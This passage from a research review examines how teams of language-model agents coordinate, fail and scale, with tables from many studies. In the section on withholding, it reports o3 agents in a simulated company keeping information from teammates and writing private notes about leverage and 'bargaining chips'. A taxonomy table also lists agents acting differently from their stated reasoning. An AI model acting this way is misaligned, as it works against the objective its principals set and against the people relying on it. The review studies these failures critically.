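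The 30 tasks had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number. At the middle level, agents mainly need information from their neighbours, as in a running total. At the hardest level, any agent may need information from any other, as when the team has to sort a list scattered among its members. The experiments covered three open-weight models and three ways of communicating: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. Varying the team size as well gave 54 combinations and 1,620 runs in all.

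For the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of agents that submitted exactly the right answer fell from 61.2 per cent in teams of two to 39.9 per cent in teams of ten and 18.1 per cent in teams of a hundred.

Larger teams also had more data to process, so this decline may not be due to coordination. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave all of a team's data to one agent. The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-120B.

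| Team size | Easiest tasks: one agent | Easiest tasks: team | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The single agent also got much worse as the data grew, so a good part of the teams' decline comes from the larger task. The team still did worse than the single agent at every size. On the hardest tasks, teams of two succeeded about half as often as the single agent, and teams of ten succeeded 85 per cent less often.

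The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The comparison implies that GPT-OSS-120B's two-agent teams had an average success rate of 61.7 per cent across the three levels, but the table of overall results gives 34.4 per cent. The single agent averaged 88.9 per cent, so the teams did worse by either figure.

The comparison also favours the single agent because the data usually fit into one model's context. Each agent's share averaged about 312 tokens, so even a hundred shares would usually fit within the 128,000-token limit. The main reason to split information between agents is that it does not fit into one context, and in that case a single agent could not serve as the baseline. The agents also had no tool for running code, which would have made it easy to add or sort numbers.

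Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is a score for partly correct answers. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1's teams scored 88.0 per cent on this measure but only 62.0 per cent for exact answers. This is weak evidence that the failure is in combining information, since an agent can produce a nearly right answer with some of the information missing.

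The researchers used the logs to classify about 300 runs, of which 148 failed. A run could have several kinds of failure. The most common, in 112 runs, was that an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough other agents. In one team of a hundred, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers. In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data it needed but still calculated wrongly, in one case getting a total of 619 instead of 620.

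The conclusion is only partly right, because although many agents failed to combine the information they had, even more stopped gathering it too early. In both cases the agent misjudged either what the data implied or whether it had enough.

Large teams sent far fewer messages than all-to-all communication would require. In teams of two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, each agent sent its colleague an average of 2.8 messages over the whole run. In teams of a hundred, each agent sent about 14 messages in total to its 99 colleagues, an average of 0.14 per colleague. The agents used an average of only 7.5 per cent of their available context, so lack of space rarely stopped them from sending more.

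DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst with shared files, at 31.5 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for broadcasts. The other two models did slightly better with shared files than with broadcasts, though both did best with direct messages. If two agents wrote to the same file at once, the system kept the later version, but the results do not show how many failures this caused.

The teams often organised themselves sensibly. When the task was to find the largest number, nearly all messages in a team of 20 went to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. On the hardest tasks, however, runs in which one agent received far more messages than average never succeeded, while the others succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the central agent being overwhelmed, which is plausible because it had to combine everyone's data, not just compare a few short results. But larger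 teams also failed more often, so team size could explain part of the difference if central agents emerged more often in larger teams.

### When agents withhold what others need

Knowledge can also stay divided because agents do not share it when asked. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed every practical reason to withhold information. Ten agents worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company with 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory listed who had what. Requests and replies were free, an agent that shared a piece also kept it, and every agent was told to maximise the company's total revenue.

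A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Across the eight models tested, general capability barely correlated with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a correlation.

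To find the cause, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. Teams of o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the maximum when a program answered all requests on their behalf, but 15 per cent when a program made all the requests and the agents had to answer. The o3 agents could evidently ask for information and use it, but did not reliably provide it.

The agents' private notes suggest why they coordinated poorly. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. A small bonus for sharing information raised the number of tasks that o3's teams completed from 34 to 100.

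The explanation fits o3-mini less well. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such phrases. Its teams reached 50 per cent of the maximum when they made their own requests, but only 17 per cent when a program made requests for everyone in every round. The researchers count this as a failure to cooperate, but the agents may have struggled with the larger number of requests.

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the team to 20 agents. They report that o3's efficiency fell from 44.6 to 18.4 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 95.1 to 30.3 per cent. These figures exaggerate the effect because efficiency is measured differently for the two team sizes. With ten agents, it is the share of tasks that agents submitted out of those for which they had all four pieces. With 20, every model's figure equals its completed tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the most the team could complete. The table uses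 the second measure for both sizes, with a maximum of 200 tasks for ten agents.

| Model | Tasks completed, 10 agents | Tasks completed, 20 agents | Share of maximum, 10 agents | Share of maximum, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
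| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 80.5% | 73.2% |

On this measure, o3 did not get worse. GPT-5-mini's share fell, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the best cooperators, declined most clearly. Of the eight models, seven completed more tasks with 20 agents, but six completed fewer tasks per agent.

Doubling the team also raised the number of messages per task for six of the models. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since even the program that played perfectly went from 7.7 to 11.5 messages per task, plausibly because it asked every agent that held a missing piece and a larger team had more such agents.

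### Which breakdowns are most common?

These experiments were designed to expose particular problems. Cemri and colleagues instead studied what goes wrong in ordinary use, collecting 1,642 logs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts studied an initial 150 logs and catalogued fourteen failure modes in a list called MAST. A language model, o1, then used MAST to label the full collection, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

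| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| Not keeping to the assigned role | 1.5% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.4%** |
| Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
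| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Making an assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding important information | 0.85% |
| **Checking the result** | **23.5%** |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

MAST's fourteen failure modes do not include false content. Cemri and colleagues treat hallucination as a limitation of the underlying model and focus on failures that better system design could reduce. MAST therefore cannot be used to measure how common hallucination is, or whether it matters more than poor coordination. If the researcher misreads a scan and everyone else does their job, MAST has a category for the failure to catch the error but none for the error itself.

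The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the logs came from GPT-4-series models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some from smaller open-weight models. Newer models may still fail in the same ways, however. In ChatDev, for example, one agent could end a conversation without the agreement of the chief executive agent. Giving the chief executive the final say improved task success by 9.4 per cent with the same model. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved it by 15.6 per cent.

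Many of the fourteen failures, such as repeating a step, missing a requirement or stopping too early, can also happen with a single agent. The study did not vary the number of agents, so it can't show which failures become more common in larger teams. A fixed list also may not suit every system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate list of failures from each system's logs, though MAST remained a strong baseline in its experiments.

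*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined how agents responded to each other in 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to recover from an error or disagreement in 94.9 per cent of these debates, and used a flawed way of reaching agreement in 83.4 per cent. The first figure is not very surprising, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

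Problems with coordination, such as a moderator choosing badly or failing to resolve a conflict, occurred in 53 per cent of the failed debates. Unlike MAST, this catalogue covers false content. About 18 per cent of these debates relied on weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence.

In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2 per cent contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were about as common as in failed debates, but coordination problems were much rarer, at 14 per cent. The labelling may explain some of this gap, because the model that labelled the failed debates was given the outcome, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not.

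Poor sharing of information appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the failed debates, and withholding made up a similarly small share of the failures in MAST. But failure to share information was the main problem for o3 in the simulated company. This is probably because the tasks differ. Agents in a debate usually all have the full question, so they have less to withhold from each other. In a team that divides its sources, as the pump company's researchers do, failures to share should matter much more than they do in these catalogues.

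The study also compared teams of three, five and seven agents. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but did not fail significantly less often overall. They were worse at using a correct answer that only a minority held at the start. Of the cases in which a correct minority either won or lost the argument, it won about 41 per cent in teams of three and about 12 per cent in teams of seven. The mix of tasks differed somewhat between team sizes, but the decline fits the earlier findings on conformity, since a lone correct agent faces at most two opponents in a team of three and up to six in a team of seven.

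Access to evidence mattered much more than team size. On questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve those documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

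## When does adding agents help, and when does it hurt?

In the evidence on team size, adding agents tends to help when the work divides into separate parts, and tends to hurt when each step depends on the last or when the agents only duplicate each other. For example, if the pump company's designer adds three agents to research three more regions, they bring in information that the team does not have yet. If the three agents instead recalculate the same growth rate and compare answers, they mostly repeat a calculation.

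Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The later version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organising the agents and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six benchmarks, ranging from financial analysis to planning in the game Minecraft. These tasks take several steps and require the agents to react to what they find, unlike the exam questions used in most studies of debate.

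### One agent and four kinds of team

| Architecture | How it works | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything and keeps the full history in its context | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work in parallel without contact, and a last step joins their outputs | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents exchange messages all-to-all for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
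| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work to three agents for up to five rounds and combines the results | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but the agents can also message each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, three of the four team designs did about as well as a single agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns. A turn is one step of reasoning and response, and overhead is the number of extra turns relative to the single agent's 7.2.

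The independent teams did worst, but unusually, the step that joins their outputs does not compare them or take a vote. Their results therefore aren't evidence against voting on independent answers, which did well in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same prompts and tools and tried to match their computing budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but the budgets seem to have matched only loosely. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while a team of three agents could take 45, with three steps per agent in each of five rounds. Judging by the paper's figures for success per thousand tokens, centralised teams also used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. A smaller total budget therefore can't explain why teams did worse on some tasks, but a larger one may explain part of their gains on others.

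### Where teams gained and lost

The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives each change as a percentage of the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent appears as +80.8 per cent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
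| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The logs suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. On a finance question, one agent studied news about regulation, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and then the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered them less broadly. A useful further test would give a single agent as many turns as the team had.

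The planning tasks had no work worth dividing among agents. A single agent made a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six pieces of diorite and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though looking up the recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

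Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast between finance and planning. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and the two scores were almost the same (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for planning). They attribute the difference to how much a task's steps depend on one another. That explanation is plausible and the logs support it, but it rests mainly on two benchmarks. The complexity score also isn't an independent measure of difficulty, because they based it partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark.

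### Does a strong single agent leave no room for a team?

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. The idea behind it is simple. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

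The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

It's also quite possible that the effect is due to chance. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the rule their most robust finding because another term kept a p-value of 0.004. But that term only shows that teams score higher on tasks where single agents do well, not that teams gain less on those tasks.

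Their other check gives some evidence for the rule, mostly where it predicted no gain, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On bug fixing and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5, which fixed 65 per cent of the bugs alone and 70 per cent in its best team. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the best of four teams will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. In three of the nine cases where the rule predicted a gain, the best team solved only one more task than the single agent. The average score of the four teams was higher than the single agent's in six of those nine cases, and lower in all seven cases where the rule predicted no gain.

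The full equation accounts for 37.3 per cent of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36.0 per cent, so the paper's detailed measures of coordination add very little. The equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues then tested it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, and each prediction was wrong. All three models still did better in their best team than as a single agent. GPT-5.2, the strongest single agent, gained least, going from 45 to 48 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48.

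### Do teams multiply errors seventeenfold?

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary on Google Research's website, describes this measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. By that description, the 17.2 does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes.

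The paper defines these figures differently. They measure how much extra work coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. They can't be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The paper has a separate measure for failed tasks:

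(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

A ratio above one means that the team failed more often than the single agent. Independent teams succeeded on 17.0 per cent of the planning tasks and single agents on 56.8 per cent, so the teams failed nearly twice as often (0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92). Centralised teams succeeded on 63.1 per cent of the finance tasks and single agents on 34.9 per cent, so the teams failed a little over half as often (0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57).

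Kim and colleagues report an overall ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. However, the ratio calculated from the average success rates in their table is 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three designs, so only the independent teams failed noticeably more often on average. Neither measure is comparable with Jamshidi's amplification factor for hallucination.

### Tests with newer models

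Newer models now outperform those in the main experiment, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later tests give mixed support for the general pattern and little support for the 45 per cent threshold.

The most direct test is *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which covers tasks where the system helps a user while following a written policy. In two combinations of model and task, a single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, so under the rule a team should have done better, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. The results varied too much to show whether teams fall further behind as models get stronger. The single agent was the better choice at every level of ability, and it cost far less.

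Giving each user a separate agent doesn't seem to help either. *Worse Together* (2026) compares one agent that serves several users with a team in which each agent serves one. The users share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Across five leading models, the teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when the agents could exchange messages. When arranging a group order or booking, the single agent fulfilled a given user's request about twice as often as the team did.

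Teams look more useful on large programming jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 alone and as a main agent that could start others. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the team scored 95.5 and the single agent 90.7, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. On NL2Repo, the single agent led by 94.4 to 90.5, and the team still cost 1.4 times as much. Each benchmark had ten tasks, run once each, so either difference could be chance. The team had larger leads, of 17.3 and 12.6 points, on two projects that ran for hours. If the lead on ProgramBench is real, adding agents helped even though the single agent already scored well above the supposed 45 per cent limit.

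*Agensh* (2026) tested much larger teams. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours for each of five large software tasks. The share of tests that their programs passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one of the tasks, a team of 1,024 reached 55.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 for 128 agents and 33.9 for one. These comparisons are at equal time, not equal cost, so a team of 128 had up to 128 times as many working hours as a single agent. It scored about one and a half times as high, which can justify the extra cost when meeting a deadline matters more than saving money.

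A model may also need a minimum level of ability to benefit from more agents. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini did better on command-line tasks with each larger configuration, while the weaker GPT-5-nano barely improved. GPT-5-mini gained most when it went from one agent to a small team. That relative gain was 15.2 per cent, but only 3.0 per cent when the scores were weighted differently. These results don't fit the idea that teams help weak models most.

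### Four agents better than two, and better than eight?

Kim and colleagues' main experiment compares one agent with teams of three, so it provides little evidence about how large a team should be. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of every size from one to eight agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, but each had its own personality and field of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and then the first agent wrote the final answer. The test questions came from six exam subjects.

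Larger teams produce longer conversations, and a long context can itself make a model less accurate. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with neutral filler text to keep the total length the same for every team size. Qwen2.5-72B answered 60.8 per cent of the abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.6 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. Li and colleagues call this pattern an inverted U and conclude that coordination, not context length, causes the decline.

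The evidence for the curve is weak. Each subject had only 17 questions, which each team answered three times, for a total of 51 answers per team. The two-agent team got 31 right, the four-agent team 37 and the eight-agent team 33. Differences of four or six answers could easily arise by chance. The other subjects had flatter curves. In physics, accuracy was the same with three to six agents and dropped at eight.

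Li and colleagues report that performance follows an inverted U if the system is "sufficiently driven", which they define as at least two team sizes matching or beating the single agent. This condition also favors their finding, because it excludes systems that got worse from the start. All the teams based on models with seven or eight billion parameters got worse in this way, so their best team size was one.

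Shared discussions in AutoGen showed a similar rise and fall. Llama-3.1-70B reached 75 per cent in abstract algebra with four and five agents and dropped to 50 per cent with six. In philosophy, it declined from 94.1 per cent with two agents to 86.7 per cent with eight, without any initial rise.

Other work also suggests that a team can become too large. *MECoBench* (2026) tested one to five agents on physical tasks in simulated environments, with a fixed limit on steps. Performance generally rose, levelled off and then fell. Larger teams held up better when the tasks involved more objects, which again suggests that agents help when there is more work to divide. In *CoCoBench* (2026), another test of agents that plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. Weaker open-weight models accounted for most of the decline, while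 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. The best team size probably depends on the model and the task, so the peak at four agents can't be assumed to apply to other systems.

### Why copies of one model add so little

When several agents answer the same question, their value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* agents makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*. The average of their answers then has an error with variance

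(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The average of *m* fully independent answers would have a variance of σ²/*m*. If we set the two equal and solve for *m*, we get the formula for double-counted reports again, which here gives the effective number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten agents with a correlation *r* of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. Adding agents raises this number toward 1/*r*, but never above it.

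| Agents | Votes at *r* = 0.1 | Votes at *r* = 0.5 | Votes at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

The statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies it to groups of models that answer questions about images. For a designer, the main lesson is that going from ten agents to a hundred adds less than a fifth of a vote when the correlation is 0.5 (middle column).

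Measured correlations between agents' answers vary a lot. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between repeated answers from one model, so 30 copies count as 1.10 independent votes. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so 30 of them would count as about 1.7. These were small models making rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, where a shared misconception can shift every answer in the same direction. Patel and colleagues found much lower correlations between copies of one model.

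Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly errors correlate across 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions, which makes the 15 models equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes. On harder questions it was 0.38, equivalent to about 2.4 votes. Models from the same developer had slightly more errors in common.

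Chen also shows that an average correlation can understate how many questions every model gets wrong. These questions matter most because no vote can produce the right answer if none of the agents gives it. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

A majority vote can also be wrong when some models answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and cost less than asking all 15. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

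None of this applies to agents that divide the work. Six researchers who each cover a different region don't vote, and each contributes a result the others lack, even if their models are similar. So the formula, which can explain why ten analysts add little to one, doesn't predict how well a team of researchers will do.

### Do different models do better?

If shared mistakes are the problem, mixing models should help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven sets of questions. Each team had 2 to 16 agents, which could differ in their model, in the role their instructions gave them (such as mathematician or logician), or in both.

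| Agents in a team differ in | Best accuracy by vote | Best accuracy by debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Role | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Model | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Model and role | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Giving different roles to copies of the same model made almost no difference, so telling three copies to act as an optimist, a sceptic and an accountant probably won't help much. Roles did seem to help when the agents used different models.

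The study's main result is that two diverse agents beat 16 identical ones, by 67.7 to 65.3 per cent, when agents vote on the answer. This is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. Two voters who disagree have no majority, and if ties are broken at random, the pair's accuracy is exactly the average of its two members' accuracies. A plain vote between two agents therefore can't benefit from their different mistakes. The figure for identical agents is also an average over the three models, including the weakest, so a pair could beat it just by containing better models or more useful instructions.

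The larger mixed teams are more convincing, since they can outvote one member's mistake. But Yang and colleagues again compare them with the average of the three uniform teams, and a designer would want to know whether they beat the best one. Among Jamshidi's attacked teams, a mixed team did not beat the best uniform team.

Mixing different models in a team can also make coordination harder. In Tessera and colleagues' survival game, six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on joint tasks than the same models did in uniform teams. They mostly did better on ordinary tasks, which partly offset the loss. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points below uniform teams of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher. Different models seem more useful when they answer the same question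 separately than when they have to work together closely.

### A single agent with the same budget

As with debate, a fair test of a team has to account for its extra model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a rule. Showing that a team is better requires comparing it with a single-agent method that used at least as much computation, but a comparison with one that used no more is enough to show that the team is no better.

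Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reviewed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single quick answer and was also tested against a stronger baseline, usually a vote on several independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the stronger baseline. Across all 474 comparisons with a stronger baseline, teams did not beat it in 74 per cent, and on average they scored 4.2 percentage points lower. But we can't infer from these results how often teams help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand and six of the nine were sceptical audits.

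Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five team designs, including debate and a chain of agents that each handled one step. All had the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that required linking several facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With only 100 tokens, hardly enough for any reasoning, debate averaged 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent. With 500 tokens, the single agent led by 39.0 to 38.0 per cent.

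Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A note based on the annual report can't reveal more about revenue than the report does. An ideal reader of the report will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the note.

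The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models can miss what matters in a long or cluttered context. Tran and Kiela point out that a team that filters such a context first may do better than a single agent. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside the single agent's context. Agents that search different sources break that assumption, because each can find documents that a single agent would not have reached. This may be why the finance teams did so well, although extra computation could also be part of the reason.

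Teams sometimes do better even on closed questions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3 percentage points on a broad set of difficult exam questions, using a similar amount of computation. A design in which a model reads several models' answers and writes a new one beat repeated sampling by 2.7 points. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small Llama model on the same benchmark, debate was 1.5 points behind, with a margin of error of ±5 points. When every agent has the same question and the same information, discussion seems to help or hurt only slightly.

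The same study also tested a task in which agents have to talk because each holds different evidence. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all received four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also received two of the six facts that pointed to the right one. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2 per cent of cases and a vote without discussion in 7.7 per cent. Discussion therefore seemed to help, but both methods did worse than picking at random, which would have succeeded in 25 per cent of cases. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. A single agent that received all ten facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate.

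## How are large teams of agents organised to keep coordination affordable?

In a star network of a hundred agents, the orchestrator reads 49,500 tokens of reports every round. Designers of large teams reduce this load by limiting who reports to whom, or replacing messages with files and tests. With each design, some agents don't receive information they might need.

### Workers that report only to an orchestrator

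The simplest design is a star, such as the one Anthropic described in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several sub-agents, each with its own context and search tools. The sub-agents read their search results and return only a condensed version. Another agent adds citations to the finished report.

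This saves tokens, but the sub-agents can duplicate each other's work. In an early version, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by making the lead agent write longer instructions, with an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries for each sub-agent. The lead agent therefore has to decide in advance what the sub-agents might otherwise have sorted out among themselves.

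The lead agent also waits for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish before it continues. One slow search can therefore hold up the entire system, and the lead agent can't redirect a sub-agent that has gone off course.

### A hundred workers in groups of ten

If an orchestrator has a hundred workers and each sends it a 500-token report per round, it has to read 50,000 tokens per round. The designer can instead put the workers into groups of ten, each with a lead that reads the group's ten reports and sends the orchestrator a 500-token summary. Each lead then reads 5,000 tokens, and so does the orchestrator. With a thousand workers and one more layer of leads, the orchestrator would still read only 5,000.

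The ten leads and the orchestrator together read 55,000 tokens, slightly more than the orchestrator would have read alone. But no single context fills up, and the leads can all read at the same time.

Each layer of summaries loses information. Suppose the workers find 1,000 facts that matter, and each summary keeps 90 per cent of the facts available to its writer. The workers' reports then contain 900 of the facts and the leads' summaries 810, so 81 per cent reach the top. With the extra layer, 73 per cent would. A conclusion that depends on two facts from different groups is more likely to be lost. If the losses are independent, both facts reach the top in only 66 per cent of cases (0.81²). The leads would probably keep less than 90 per cent, since each has to fit ten reports into the length of one, which leaves about 50 tokens per worker.

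Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, arrived at a similar hierarchy when its agents built a web browser from scratch. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes the February 2026 version. A planner at the top divides the job and can hand a large part to a sub-planner, which can divide it again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and sends a single hand-off to the planner that assigned the task. The hand-off includes concerns and unexpected findings as well as the result, so the planner receives information beyond what it requested.

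Cursor originally had an integrator agent that checked the workers' changes and merged them into the shared code. Cursor removed it because it became a bottleneck when hundreds of workers had to wait for it. A verification gate could cause the same delay if every hand-off in a large team had to pass through it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also failed, because a single typo could stall the system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor instead tolerated a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a clean-up pass before release.

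### Neighbours and shared files

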